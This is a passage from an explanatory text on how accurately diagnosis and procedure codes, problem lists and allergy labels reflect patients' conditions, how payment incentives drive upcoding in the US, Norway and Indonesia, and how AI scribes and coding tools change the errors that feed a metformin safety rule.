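Some mismatches arise because a chart can be read in more than one way. Researchers measure this by giving the same charts to two coders. The percentage of charts they agree on is misleading for rare codes. If each coder independently gives a code to a random 10 of 100 charts, they will agree on about 82 charts by chance, mostly because neither used the code. The usual measure, kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two coders agree on 90 charts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

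*Field testing a new ICD coding system* (2022) measured agreement between two coders using ICD-11, the newest version of the international list. After 40 hospital charts, their kappa for the patient's main condition was only 0.50, although they had to agree only on the broad heading, such as heart attack, not the type. With more training and advice from experts, they got above 0.8. Unfamiliarity with the system probably explains some of the early disagreement, but the coders also had to work from complete hospital charts, which are harder to code than short texts. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* (2024), two people coded diagnoses that family doctors had typed, and kappa was 0.81 or higher for 69 of 105 codes. For chronic kidney disease, it was 0.954.

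*Development and Psychometric Validation of a Multidimensional Clinical Coding Quality Assessment Instrument* (2026) notes that coding auditors also disagree more when the work requires interpretation, such as deciding which secondary diagnoses to list. This matters for the metformin rule because advanced kidney disease is often a secondary diagnosis in patients admitted for another reason.

Coders can agree on a code that doesn't match the patient's condition. Two well-trained coders who read "probable pulmonary embolism" in an inpatient's discharge summary will both enter I26.99, whether or not the patient had a clot.

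### Procedure codes

The ranges that Campbell and colleagues report cover only diagnoses, so they don't apply to a procedure code such as 0DTJ4ZZ, for the removal of an appendix. Procedure codes are probably more accurate. Staff perform an operation at a known time and the surgeon writes a report on it, so the coder doesn't have to rely on anyone's inference about a hidden disease.

Other codes for services leave more room for judgement. *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment* (2023) compared the billing codes that emergency physicians chose for children's visits with those chosen by an auditor. The codes matched in 68.7% of 150 charts, and in 55% of the 20 cases where the child was admitted.

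A procedure code can also be missing because the operation took place in another hospital or before the current record began. A program that reads only one hospital's codes would treat a patient whose appendix was removed elsewhere as still having one.

### Gaps in problem lists

The problem list avoids some of the faults of billing codes, but clinicians leave many problems off it. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) cite their own earlier measurements in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*. In one hospital network, the list included the problem for 78.5% of patients with breast cancer, 61.9% of those with diabetes, 50.7% of those with hypertension and 4.7% of those with renal insufficiency or failure. If the metformin program had relied on that network's problem lists, it would have missed nearly all the patients with weak kidneys. The figure may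 have been higher for the most advanced stages, since clinicians tend to list severe disease more reliably than mild disease.

The completeness of problem lists also varies between institutions. A 2015 comparison of ten institutions found that 60.2% to 99.4% of patients with laboratory evidence of diabetes had it on their problem list. Nearly complete lists are therefore possible, at least for one common disease. But a rule that relies on the problem list would fail for about two in five of these patients at the institution with the lowest share.

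When Wright and colleagues interviewed and observed 63 clinicians, many said they had stopped updating the list because it was incomplete, which made it less complete and discouraged their colleagues from updating it too. The 2023 trial, run in four American health systems, tested software that searched test results, prescriptions and billing codes for signs of 12 heart, lung and blood conditions, and prompted clinicians to add any that were missing. Clinicians who saw the prompts added the problem in 22.1% of cases, compared with 2.3% for those who didn't. Even with prompts, more than three quarters of the suspected gaps remained. Some of the prompts must have been wrong, though earlier checks had suggested that most were right. In a separate project on patients who had lost their spleen, the same group found that paying junior doctors $1.45 per chart to confirm the operation worked at least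 twice as well as a prompt.

More recent evidence supports this. *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* (Nair, Bekker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 103 studies and cites earlier findings that problem lists omit 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions. One reviewed study, from 2021, also found duplicate entries for 10% of about 546,000 patients, and another, from 2025, found that diagnoses stayed on the list long after the illness should have ended. Even so, a 2022 study of 1.2 million patients at community health centres found that problem lists captured more chronic conditions than the diagnoses recorded at visits. A program may therefore do better with a poorly maintained problem list than with visit codes alone.

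### What a missing code means

Code lists contain tens of thousands of entries for diseases but very few for recording that a disease has been ruled out. Programs therefore usually treat the absence of a code as the absence of the disease. But a code can also be absent because nobody tested the patient, because the physician wrote the diagnosis only in the notes, or because another hospital holds the record. In a 2025 study of children that Nair and colleagues include, 20% of the recognised cases of high blood pressure appeared only in free text. A person who never sees a doctor has no codes at all, so a program that makes this assumption would treat them as having no diseases.

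Researchers can measure this with negative predictive value, the share of patients without the code who don't have the disease. Campbell and colleagues give an interquartile range of 90.0% to 99.5% for it. The measure is high whenever a disease is rare, so a high value doesn't show that coders catch most cases. In the second of the two imaginary clinics, which has 20 cases among 1,000 patients, coders miss a quarter of the cases and the negative predictive value is still 99.5%. It would be 98% even if they never used the code.

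When a disease is common, many patients with no entry for it can still have it. King, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity*, compared problem lists with full charts for 200 heart failure patients aged 65 or over who had come to one American emergency department in 2019. According to the charts, 180 of them had uncomplicated hypertension, but the problem lists showed it for only 140. Of the 60 patients with no such entry, 40 had the condition, so the negative predictive value was 33.3%.

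A missing entry lowered the probability of hypertension in that group from 90% to 67%, which is still too high to rule the condition out. How far the probability falls depends on the code's sensitivity and on how common the disease is, and a program can't work out either from the patient's record. The lists were also least accurate for the sickest patients, averaging 3.3 errors for those with eight chronic conditions besides heart failure, compared with 0.6 for those with two.

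### Penicillin allergy labels

Allergy labels, by contrast, are attached to far too many people. About 10% of people report a penicillin allergy, and more than 90% of those can safely lose the label after a detailed history or a test, according to *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions aimed at delabeling* (2024). In *Comparing pharmacists versus allergists in low-risk penicillin allergy delabelling* (2024), a Hong Kong study, staff assessed 311 patients with skin tests and supervised doses of the drug. They cleared 291 (93.6%), and the other 20 had a positive result.

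A common cause of incorrect penicillin allergy labels is that someone records a side effect such as nausea as an allergy (Kennedy, McEwen and Guthrie, 2024, *P24 Penicillin allergy de labelling*). Some people also lose a real allergy over the years. A clinic can add the label after one sentence from the patient, but few clinics have time for the assessment needed to remove it.

The 90% figure applies mainly to patients whom staff considered safe to assess. In *PEN-DEL* (2026), a project with older hospital patients, only 34 of 87 people with a label qualified for assessment. Staff removed the label from 24 of them but restored one after the patient developed a rash about a week later. Nobody tested the other 53, so the share of true allergies among them is unknown. Results also depend on the method. *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling* (2025)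 reviewed projects that had cleared between 45% and 100% of their patients. In the 45% project, staff removed labels without giving a test dose, so the figure is the share they felt able to clear, and more of the labels may have been false.

A program that refuses penicillin to anyone with a penicillin allergy label would rarely cause an allergic reaction. But when the label is wrong, the patient may be given an alternative antibiotic unnecessarily. These alternatives are associated with more complications and longer hospital stays, and their unnecessary use encourages resistance.

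### What codes do well

For diagnoses, the presence of a code is more reliable than its absence. In the study by King and colleagues, when the problem list showed one of the ten most common conditions, it was right at least 88% of the time, and specificity was never below 96.7%. Together with the results for heart attack and the specific types of stroke, this means that a rule that acts on the presence of a well-chosen code will often act on the right patients but will probably miss others who have the condition.

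Researchers also seldom need to rely on a single code. They can require two codes on different dates, or combine codes with prescriptions and test results. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Validated Administrative Data-Based ICD-10 Algorithms for Chronic Conditions*, found 61 studies of algorithms of this general kind from several countries. For more than 40 chronic conditions, including kidney diseases, at least one algorithm had both a sensitivity and a PPV of 70% or more. About half of the studies had an algorithm that met this standard. The standard is useful for counting cases in a population, but it allows an algorithm to miss up to three in ten patients who have the condition, which is a lot for a rule meant to prevent harm.

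A program that requires both a code and a matching prescription makes fewer false identifications but misses more patients than one that accepts either. Nair and colleagues include a 2016 study of 603 emergency patients in which a simple algorithm inferred diseases from the medication list. It found more cases of every condition than the problem list or the attending physicians did, but made more false identifications for conditions such as hypertension, which physicians treat in varied ways.

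For metformin, a program could act on either an N18 code or a filtration rate below 30. This rule would have caught the woman with the suspected embolism, whose filtration rate was 24 but whose record had no code for kidney disease. Campbell and colleagues excluded such combinations from their review to measure the codes alone, so their figures understate what a careful user of the whole record can achieve.

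### How good is the chart?

Almost all of these numbers depend on the reference standard being right. In 53.6% of the studies that Campbell and colleagues reviewed, that standard was a medical chart. A chart review tests whether the coder represented the documentation correctly, so a code that repeats a physician's mistake counts as accurate. Suppose that in the first imaginary clinic nobody had tested the five uncoded patients, so their charts don't mention kidney disease. A chart review would find 15 patients with the disease, all of them coded, and report a sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 75%.

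Other reference standards also have weaknesses. About 11% of the studies compared codes with another administrative database, which may contain the same mistakes, and about 10% used laboratory tests. Campbell and colleagues rated 44.6% of all the studies as having a high risk of bias in the reference standard, compared with 18.2% for the selection of patients and 3.9% for the definition of the codes.

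Two of the studies described above show how this happens. Burles and colleagues checked scan reports only when the code and the physician's diagnosis disagreed, so if a physician wrongly diagnosed an embolism and the coder recorded that diagnosis, the code counted as correct. In the study by King and colleagues, the software had filled in many of the notes from the problem list, using templates, so the reviewers were partly checking the list against itself. For obesity, the researchers used recorded height and weight instead, and the list included only 28.6% of cases, the lowest figure among the ten most common conditions. Clinicians may not bother to list obesity, but the list might also have done worse on other conditions if the researchers could have measured them as directly.

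Chart reviewers also need training. Before the ICD-11 field test could use its charts as a standard, two nurses read them in batches of ten and retrained whenever their agreement on 17 conditions was poor.

Codes can look inaccurate because of the criteria used to check them. McCormick and colleagues describe an Italian study, published in 2010, that checked heart attack codes from 2003 against two sets of criteria, using the same 372 records. Under American Heart Association criteria, which take troponin into account, the PPV for a definite heart attack was 86%. Under the older MONICA criteria, which an international research project had developed before troponin tests existed, it was 53%. About a third of the patients had had a definite heart attack by one definition but not the other, so whether their codes were right depends on the definition used.

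For kidney function, the hospital can check codes against laboratory results, which are more direct evidence than a chart reviewer's opinion. It can find every patient whose filtration rate has stayed below 30 for at least three months and count how many have the code N18.4, N18.5 or N18.6. This would show how often its coders and physicians turn a known laboratory result into a code, but it would not cover patients whose blood has not been tested.

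## How payment changes what is coded

Suppose the hospital runs this check and finds that 60% of its patients with failing kidneys have one of the three codes. That percentage may later change even if the patients' kidney function does not. American hospitals and insurers earn more for some codes than for others, so when those payments change, physicians and coders have a reason to document differently.

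### What one more diagnosis is worth

Medicare pays a fixed price for most hospital stays. Grouper software assigns each stay to a payment category called a diagnosis-related group (DRG), and stays in the same DRG should cost roughly the same to treat. Each DRG has a weight, which reflects how expensive its stays are compared with others. The payment is the hospital's base rate multiplied by this weight, plus any supplements for teaching hospitals and for hospitals with many poor patients.

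*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2003) reports that in 1988 the weight for an irregular heartbeat was 0.8535 with a complication and 0.5912 without one. "Complication" here includes other illnesses the patient already had. At an illustrative base rate of $5,000, the hospital would receive $4,268 for a complicated stay and $2,956 for an uncomplicated one. A single secondary diagnosis would therefore add $1,312, or 44%, even if the hospital did nothing extra because of it.

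Many conditions now have three DRG levels. Joiner, Lin and Pantano (2024), in *Upcoding in medicare*, give the example of diabetes, which has one DRG for stays without complications, one for stays with a complication and one for stays with a major complication. They write that before a reform in 2007–2008, a chronic condition such as diabetes could raise the payment by itself, but afterwards the hospital had to document something acute, such as gangrene in a diabetic patient's foot ulcer.

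Medicare still counts advanced kidney disease, treating N18.4 as a complication and N18.6 as a major one. But the DRGs for pulmonary embolism distinguish only major complications, so N18.4 would have added nothing to the payment for the woman with the suspected clot. If she had come in with an irregular heartbeat, the same code could have raised the payment. A hospital that sends queries mainly when the answer could raise the payment would therefore ask about her kidneys if she had an irregular heartbeat, but not if she had a suspected clot.

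In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the insurer receives a fixed amount per member instead of per stay and has to cover the member's care out of it. To stop insurers from seeking out healthy members, CMS uses risk adjustment, which multiplies this amount by a risk score. The score is the sum of points for age, sex and chronic conditions, with extra points for some combinations of diagnoses. The diagnoses come from the previous year's records.

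In an example with invented but plausible numbers, the base amount is $1,000 a month and a member has 0.5 points for age and sex and 0.2 for diabetes, so the insurer receives $700 a month. If a physician also records heart failure, which adds 0.3 points plus 0.1 for having both diseases, the monthly payment rises to $1,100. The insurer then receives $4,800 more over the year, whether or not the member needs any heart treatment that year.

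### What hospitals did when prices changed

Upcoding means coding a patient as more complex than they would be coded if payment did not depend on complexity. It is hard to measure from prices alone, because CMS raises the weights of DRGs whose costs have gone up, so prices and severity tend to rise together. Dafny found a case where prices changed for a different reason. Until 1987, many DRGs came in pairs, and the higher one covered patients with complications and everyone over 69. Government analysts then found that uncomplicated patients over 69 had hospital charges only 4% higher than younger ones, while complications added 30%. Medicare dropped the age criterion in 1988 and recalculated the weights. On average, the weight of the higher DRG in a pair rose by 11.3% and that of the lower one fell by 6.2%, so coding a complication increased the payment by much more than before.

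Hospitals responded by coding more complications, especially where the gap between the two prices had widened most. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Dafny estimates the gain at $330–425 million a year. The published version, Dafny (2005), reports little evidence that hospitals admitted more of the patients whose prices had risen, or treated them more intensively. If the patients had really become sicker, their care would probably have shown some sign of it.

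Other American evidence from that period supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Dafny cites a study by Carter, Newhouse and Relles in which expert coders reviewed a national sample of records. The researchers attributed a third of the rise in average DRG weight between 1986 and 1987 to upcoding, with a wide margin of error. Silverman and Skinner found that between 1989 and 1996 hospitals assigned a growing share of patients with pneumonia and similar infections to the most expensive DRG available, while death rates among these patients fell.

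The effect may since have weakened. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) compared coding before and after the 2007 reform. Before the reform, each extra unit of difference in weight between the lower and higher DRG was associated with a 0.63 percentage point increase in the share of patients coded to the higher one. After the reform, the paper found no positive association. Even the earlier effect was small, because the difference in weight for an irregular heartbeat in 1988 was only about a quarter of a unit.

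### Norway and Indonesia

Norway's hospitals are mostly public and receive part of their budget through DRGs. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (Anthun, Bjørngaard and Magnussen, 2016) studied 3.2 million stays from 1999 to 2008 in 76 pairs of complicated and uncomplicated DRGs. It measured the price gap within each pair in DRG points, where one point is roughly the cost of an average patient. In pairs where the gap was one point larger, the share of complicated stays was 14.2 percentage points higher. The average gap was only 0.28 points, which corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points.

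However, coding hardly changed when the price gap within a DRG pair changed from year to year. A one-point change in the gap was associated with a difference of 0.4 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. This comparison is more telling because it follows the same pair over time, which leaves fewer differences besides price. Anthun and colleagues still think the first result reflects incentives, since they see no medical reason why costlier complications should also be more common. They also concede that the yearly price changes may have been too small to affect coding. Among medical patients alone, a one-point change was associated with a rise of 5.1 percentage points, perhaps because surgical cases leave less room for choice in coding.

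A later study, *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* (Anthun, 2021), used patient-level data up to 2012, covering 5.5 million stays in DRG pairs, to test how well the price gap predicted which patients hospitals would code as complicated. Before adjustment, each extra point in the price gap multiplied the odds by 1.39. Adjusting for age, length of stay and similar characteristics reduced this to 1.15. For 2008–2012, with deaths and readmissions also included, it was 1.05, which Anthun treats as no effect. Most of the apparent influence of price therefore came from differences between patients.

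In 1999, 27.9% of these Norwegian hospital stays counted as complicated. The share rose to 44.0% by 2006 and then settled at around 42.5%. This rise came mainly from hospitals learning to record secondary diagnoses under a payment system introduced in 1997, rather than from patients being sicker. A rule tuned on the 1999 records would therefore have fired far more often by 2006. The codes still carried clinical information, however. Between 2008 and 2012, patients who died within 30 days of admission had 4.7 times the odds of being in the complicated group, after adjustment for age and length of stay.

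Indonesia provides a test of the opposite change, a cut in the reward for severity. It introduced national health insurance in 2014, with three severity levels for each DRG. In 2016, officials who expected upcoding narrowed the price gaps between levels, by different amounts for different DRGs. Chalkley, Hidayat and colleagues (2021) compared claims from 2015 and 2017 in *The sensitivity of hospital coding to prices*. The average ratio of the highest price to the lowest within a DRG fell from 2.9 to 2.1.

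From 2015 to 2017, the share of patients at the top severity level fell from 6.05% to 5.46%, so there were 39,468 fewer such patients in 2017 than if the share had not changed. Chalkley and colleagues link 15,517 of these to the price changes, equal to about 4% of all patients coded as most severe in 2015. The response was several times larger in private hospitals than in public ones. The estimate is rough because there was no untreated group for comparison and the insurance scheme grew from 53% to 67% of the population in those two years. But a broad change in who was insured would not easily explain why severity fell more in DRGs whose price gaps had narrowed more.

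### The same patient in two New York hospitals

A code can also depend on how other patients pay. Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices in New York State*, examined 1.6 million hospital stays by people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each person had been in at least two hospitals between 2010 and 2014, so the researchers could compare the same person's codes between hospitals.

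Private insurers pay much more than Medicaid, so a hospital with many privately insured patients has more reason to buy coding software and train coders. The researchers sorted hospitals into quarters by their share of privately insured patients, which averaged 9% in the lowest quarter and 41% in the highest. They then measured how the number of diagnoses changed when a patient moved between hospitals in the lowest and highest quarters, compared with patients who moved between two hospitals in the lowest quarter.

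| Patients | Move from lowest to highest quarter | Move from highest to lowest quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | +1.37 | −1.67 |
| Arrived by ambulance | +1.45 | −2.27 |
| Stroke or heart attack | +2.18 | −3.49 |

It is hard to attribute the first row to sicker people choosing better hospitals rather than to coding, because the difference was larger for people having a stroke, who usually go to the nearest hospital. The fall after a move in the other direction is also hard to explain by illness, since chronic diseases seldom disappear between admissions.

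The effect varied by condition. For conditions that earlier research had found hospitals code more intensively when it pays, such as depression and chronic kidney disease, a patient was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have at least one recorded in a hospital with 40% private patients than in one with 10%. For conditions that leave less room for discretion, such as multiple sclerosis and skull fractures, Dragan and colleagues found no difference. This is a problem for the metformin rule because an abnormal kidney test produces no code until somebody writes the diagnosis down.

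### Exaggeration in the ward and in the coding office

A hospital's clinical department and its management can both shift a code upwards, and *Buying efficiency* (Spika and Zweifel, 2019) models what happens when both have a reason to. Only the clinical department sees how ill the patient is. It reports a severity to the management in the medical record, and the management's coding office turns this into a second report, which is the only one the payer sees.

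In the model, a chief physician values treating the patient, more so if the illness is severe, and the money that management passes on to the department. Management cares about the difference between what the payer sends and what the department receives. If management dictates the terms, the physician can gain by overstating severity to management, and management can gain by overstating it to the payer, so the two distortions add up. If they bargain over the terms instead, they do best by maximizing their combined gain and splitting it. The physician then has no reason to mislead management, so only the distortion towards the payer remains. Spika and Zweifel conclude that a payer may do well to encourage bargaining inside hospitals, even at some extra cost.

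This is theory, and real departments don't have one chief physician with a simple utility function, but the examples are realistic. A coder can choose the better-paid of two possible main diagnoses. A department can record a newborn's weight as lower than it was, since low birth weight brings a higher payment. Birth weight is measured on a scale, so payment can distort measurements as well as diagnoses wherever a person enters them by hand. A department can also keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary, in which case the record is accurate but the incentive has changed the care.

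### Private Medicare plans

Most of the money at stake in American upcoding is in Medicare Advantage. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate that members of these private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to providers. Because private plans may attract healthier people, they studied whole local markets instead of just comparing members of the two programs. Switching from public to private insurance doesn't change the average health of a county's older residents, so a rise in their average risk score as private plans grow points to coding.

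CMS responds by cutting payments to all plans by 5.9%, the legal minimum. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, notes the criticism that a uniform cut ignores how much plans differ. A plan whose coding raises its scores by 6% would roughly break even after the cut, while a plan at 16% would keep about nine percentage points of the increase. A plan that codes no more intensively than traditional Medicare would lose money, which gives cautious plans a reason to code more.

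Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Joiner and colleagues cite a CMS figure of more than $15 billion for fiscal year 2021, or 4.2% of payments to private plans, and estimates of $12 billion to $25 billion from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. Dowd cites a later MedPAC estimate of $50 billion for 2024. Growth in the private plans explains part of the increase, but the estimates also depend on method. A chart audit counts only diagnoses that the chart does not support, whereas a population comparison counts every diagnosis beyond what traditional Medicare would have recorded.

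Joiner and colleagues estimated upcoding in traditional Medicare using a federal programme that audits about 50,000 randomly chosen claims in each reporting period. They estimate that between 2010 and 2019 upcoding of hospital stays cost $656 million a year, or 0.53% of spending under the part of Medicare that covers hospitals, and upcoding of physicians' services cost $2.38 billion a year, or 2.43% of spending under the part that covers physicians. The rate of hospital payment errors from incorrect coding peaked at 1.94% in 2013 and was 0.55% in 2019. In every year, the auditors objected more often to admissions they judged unnecessary than to incorrect coding.

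These low percentages are shares of money, so they don't mean that 99% of codes match the patient. A missing code that wouldn't have changed the DRG, for example, doesn't affect them. Like chart reviews, the audits also usually pass a code that rests on a physician's exaggeration. Auditors from the health department's Office of Inspector General have partly avoided this problem by looking for codes that conflict with other data, such as an embolism diagnosis in a patient who never received a blood thinner.

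### Mortality ratios in England

Reputation can affect coding in the same way as payment. For years the best-known measure of English hospitals was the hospital standardised mortality ratio, which divides a hospital's deaths by the number expected from its patients' recorded characteristics and multiplies the result by 100. In the original version of the ratio, a palliative care code raised the expected number of deaths, and so lowered the ratio, because patients admitted for comfort at the end of life are likely to die however good the hospital is.

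Suppose a hospital has 120 deaths where the formula predicts 100, giving a ratio of 120. If its coders then search the notes for any contact with the palliative care team, and the added codes raise expected deaths to 120, the ratio falls to 100 even though the number of deaths hasn't changed. The new codes may all be correct, if the coders had previously missed palliative care, or some may describe patients who saw the team only because their treatment had gone wrong.

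The ratio alone can't distinguish these cases, and mistaking one for the other can do harm in either direction. When Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the English Midlands, had a high mortality ratio in 2007, its managers blamed poor coding. The regulator investigated and in 2009 reported appalling standards of emergency care. England's official mortality indicator does not adjust for palliative care, and the health service publishes each trust's rate of palliative-care coding separately.

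### Exaggerated or previously unrecorded?

Researchers disagree about whether the extra codes reflect upcoding or more accurate coding. The 2007 Medicare reform required hospitals to document complications more carefully to be paid for them, and revenue rose. According to Joiner and colleagues, Cook and Averett concluded that upcoding could account for an additional 3% in payments, but didn't consider whether coding had become more accurate. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin studied the same reform and attributed an increase of $1.08 billion, or 0.86% of spending on hospital stays, to better coding. It is hard to tell the two apart from claims, because a claim looks the same whether the coder invented a complication or recorded a real one that coders used to skip. Norway's health directorate defined "DRG creep", elsewhere a term for manipulation, as more complete coding of patients.

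Dowd sets fraud aside as illegal and argues that somebody observed and documented most of the remaining extra diagnoses in private plans. He objects that these diagnoses didn't necessarily make the patient more expensive to treat. He cites a study of diagnoses that insurers collected through health questionnaires and chart reviews, in which 36.1% to 46.6% of the resulting risk scores were not associated with greater use of care. He would pay only for the condition treated at each visit, plus any other condition that CMS had certified as making that treatment more expensive.

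This is sensible for a payer, but a payment reform that makes spending more accurate could also make a drug rule less safe. On Dowd's account, Medicare shouldn't pay for a diagnosis of stable stage 4 kidney disease in a patient who needs no treatment for it this year, yet the metformin rule exists for exactly this patient. If CMS adopted the proposal, insurers would lose their reason to search charts for untreated conditions, and N18.4 might become rarer in the record while kidney disease stayed as common.

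Invented diagnoses, like other false codes, do more harm in a rule that starts a treatment than in one that withholds a drug. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to know which diagnoses a hospital upcodes and whether the extra codes describe real disease.

### Codes that nobody pays for

Undercoding gets less attention because it costs payers nothing, but estimates of upcoding depend on how much of it there is. When Geruso and Layton find higher scores in private plans, their baseline is traditional Medicare, where a physician usually gains nothing by recording a second or third diagnosis. Some of the difference may therefore be illness that goes unrecorded in traditional Medicare. The same doubt applies to Dragan and colleagues' New York study. The city's public hospitals, which have acknowledged that they undercoded for years, were all in the lowest quarter for private patients and supplied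 nearly half of that quarter's stays. The main association held when the study excluded them, but it doesn't show whether the well-funded hospitals recorded too much or the others too little.

Both probably happen, and both probably depend on money in a predictable way. Hospitals with resources and a reason to use them record more, particularly for conditions that take judgement to diagnose, so patients elsewhere look healthier in their records than they are. The metformin program would then protect patients less well in hospitals that serve mainly poor people, even though the proven rule and the software are the same.

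Because coding errors can depend on payment rules, a hospital can't measure their rate once and rely on it. CMS recalculates the DRG weights every year, and its latest overhaul of the risk-adjustment model removed some disease categories and changed which diagnoses count towards others. The hospital that found its codes in 60% of patients with failing kidneys would have to repeat the measurement after changes like these, and measure separately for patients whose insurers pay in different ways. Two codes recorded under the same payment rule can also be wrong for the same reason, so the second may not be an independent check on the first.

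## When software writes the note and the code

In the cases described so far, people wrote the notes and chose most of the codes, but software now does part of both jobs. An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation, and a coding tool proposes billing codes from the record. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

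### How a scribe drafts the note

Suppose the woman with the suspected embolism sees her family doctor two weeks after leaving hospital, and the practice uses a scribe. Speech recognition software transcribes a recording of the conversation, and a language model rewrites the transcript as a note with the usual headings, leaving out the small talk. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then has the same standing as a note the doctor typed.

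A software scribe can capture some details that the doctor would otherwise leave out of the note. If the woman mentions that her calf hurt before she became breathless, the draft can include it even if the doctor was busy with the blood-pressure cuff. GAO lists more detailed notes among the possible benefits.

The software can also add information or put it in the wrong place. Suppose the woman says that her father was on dialysis and that somebody at the hospital called her own kidneys "a bit slow". A good draft would list the dialysis under family history and record what she said about her kidneys. A bad draft might attribute her father's kidney failure to her. It might also add "chronic kidney disease, stage 4", a diagnosis that fits her filtration rate of 24 but that nobody in the room mentioned. All these versions would read equally well, so the doctor has to catch any mistake by remembering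 the conversation.

Careful checking takes time, and clinicians use scribes largely to save time. In one study that GAO cites, scribes reduced documentation time by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. Spending two extra minutes checking each draft would erase that saving. *The Feed* (hitdoc, 2026), a physician's newsletter, describes a busy afternoon when the fourth of six drafts looks right and the physician signs it. The writer admits to having done this too. This anecdote doesn't show how often wrong drafts get through.

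### How a coding tool proposes codes

A coding tool searches the signed note, test results and other documents for words and numbers that point to a diagnosis. It then matches each diagnosis to the code list and shows its suggestions to a coder. According to GAO, such tools are already widely used. Newer ones may assign the codes without a coder, so the amount of human checking varies.

| Step | Input | Output | Human check |
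|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Recording | Transcript | Only indirect, through the draft note |
| Drafting | Transcript | Draft note | The clinician reads and signs it |
| Suggesting codes | Signed note, test results, other documents | Proposed codes | A coder accepts or rejects them |
| Autonomous coding | The same | Final codes | None for each claim, though a hospital may audit samples |

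Laboratory values are a special case because a coding tool, like a hospital coder, can't properly turn a filtration rate of 24 into the code N18.4 without a provider's statement of the diagnosis. But software can draft a query to the physician or put the diagnosis into a draft note. Once the physician agrees or signs, the record contains the required statement and the coder may assign the code. The official guidelines rely on a clinician to judge whether the number supports the diagnosis, but a hurried signature also meets their requirement.

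The newsletter gives the example of a mild anaemia that needed only iron tablets after discharge. No physician would have written it down, but the software did, and the diagnosis became part of the permanent record once the physician signed the note. The diagnosis was true, but unlike most earlier diagnoses of anaemia, it entered the record without a physician having thought it worth mentioning.

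Such tools could help the metformin program, because software that checks every result could have prompted someone to record the woman's kidney disease. But much depends on what the hospital sets the tool to look for. A tool that ranks its suggestions by revenue might have left out her kidney disease, because the code N18.4 would not have raised the payment for her stay.

### The perception gap, one step earlier

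Symbolic input was appealing because somebody else had already interpreted the patient's condition. With a software scribe and a coding tool, learned models do much of that interpretation from speech and prose. Nobody can define formally which conversations mean that a patient has stage 4 kidney disease, so no verifier can prove that these models produce N18.4 when they should. The metformin rule still only compares characters, but the perception gap has returned in the software that supplies them.

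A fair objection is that the gap existed before the software, since nobody had formally defined what physicians and coders did either. A software scribe that makes fewer mistakes than a tired physician would give the rule better inputs. Software is also easier to test. A hospital can run the same 500 charts through a coding tool before and after every update, which would be slow and expensive with human coders.

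Software changes how errors are distributed. Physicians and coders make many different mistakes, whereas a fault in a widely sold model can put the same false entry into thousands of records. A model update can also change how often a code appears even when the code list, the payment rules and the patients stay the same, so a hospital would have to check its codes again after each update.

Errors also become harder to find. If an AI scribe invents a diagnosis and a coding tool then reads the scribe's note, the code matches the note, and a chart review would count it as correct. King and colleagues had a similar problem with notes that software had filled in from the problem list. The original recording could reveal the error, but GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which limits independent checking.

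A code doesn't show how it was assigned. N18.4 looks the same whether a physician made the diagnosis or accepted a suggestion without reading it, just as I26.99 looks the same whether an embolism was confirmed or only "probable". A hospital could record the origin of each code separately, and a rule could then treat unreviewed suggestions differently. But that record would show only that somebody clicked "accept", not how carefully they read the suggestion.

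### How accurate are the tools?

GAO reports that few independent studies have evaluated the accuracy of these tools. It warns that inaccuracies could harm patients or lead insurers to pay too much or too little. The only accuracy figure it gives comes from a developer, which claims its coding software was more than 95% accurate in a five-hospital health system and saved the emergency departments more than $1 million a year in coding costs.

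That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted. If 95% of individual codes were right, a typical stay had 12 codes, and errors were independent, only about 54% of stays would be free of errors. The figure would also be the same whether the 5% were trivial slips or missed kidney failure. If the developer counted only the codes the software produced, the figure would not include missing codes, which are the errors that matter most for a rule that withholds a drug.

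What the developer compared the codes with also matters. Experienced human coders often disagree, so 95% agreement with a single coder might be about as good as any tool could achieve. When a coder sees the software's suggestion before choosing, agreement partly measures how readily the coder accepts suggestions. A better test would have coders work without seeing the output, and would compare the results with laboratory values where possible.

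*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) is an older study that still influences the debate. It tested whether general-purpose language models could produce the matching codes when given the official descriptions of codes used at a New York health system. The best model, GPT-4, produced exactly the right code for 34% of nearly 16,000 ICD-10-CM descriptions.

This result is weak evidence of how well a current coding tool performs. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models had to produce codes without looking them up. A commercial product can search the official list, which makes matching a description to its code fairly easy and rules out codes that don't exist. The harder task is deciding which diagnoses the chart supports, and the 2024 test didn't measure that.

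### Blue Cross and the $942 million

More evidence is available on spending than on accuracy. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 American health insurers that cover more than 100 million people, published an analysis of its members' hospital claims. The association estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to members' costs, and it put much of the blame on AI tools.

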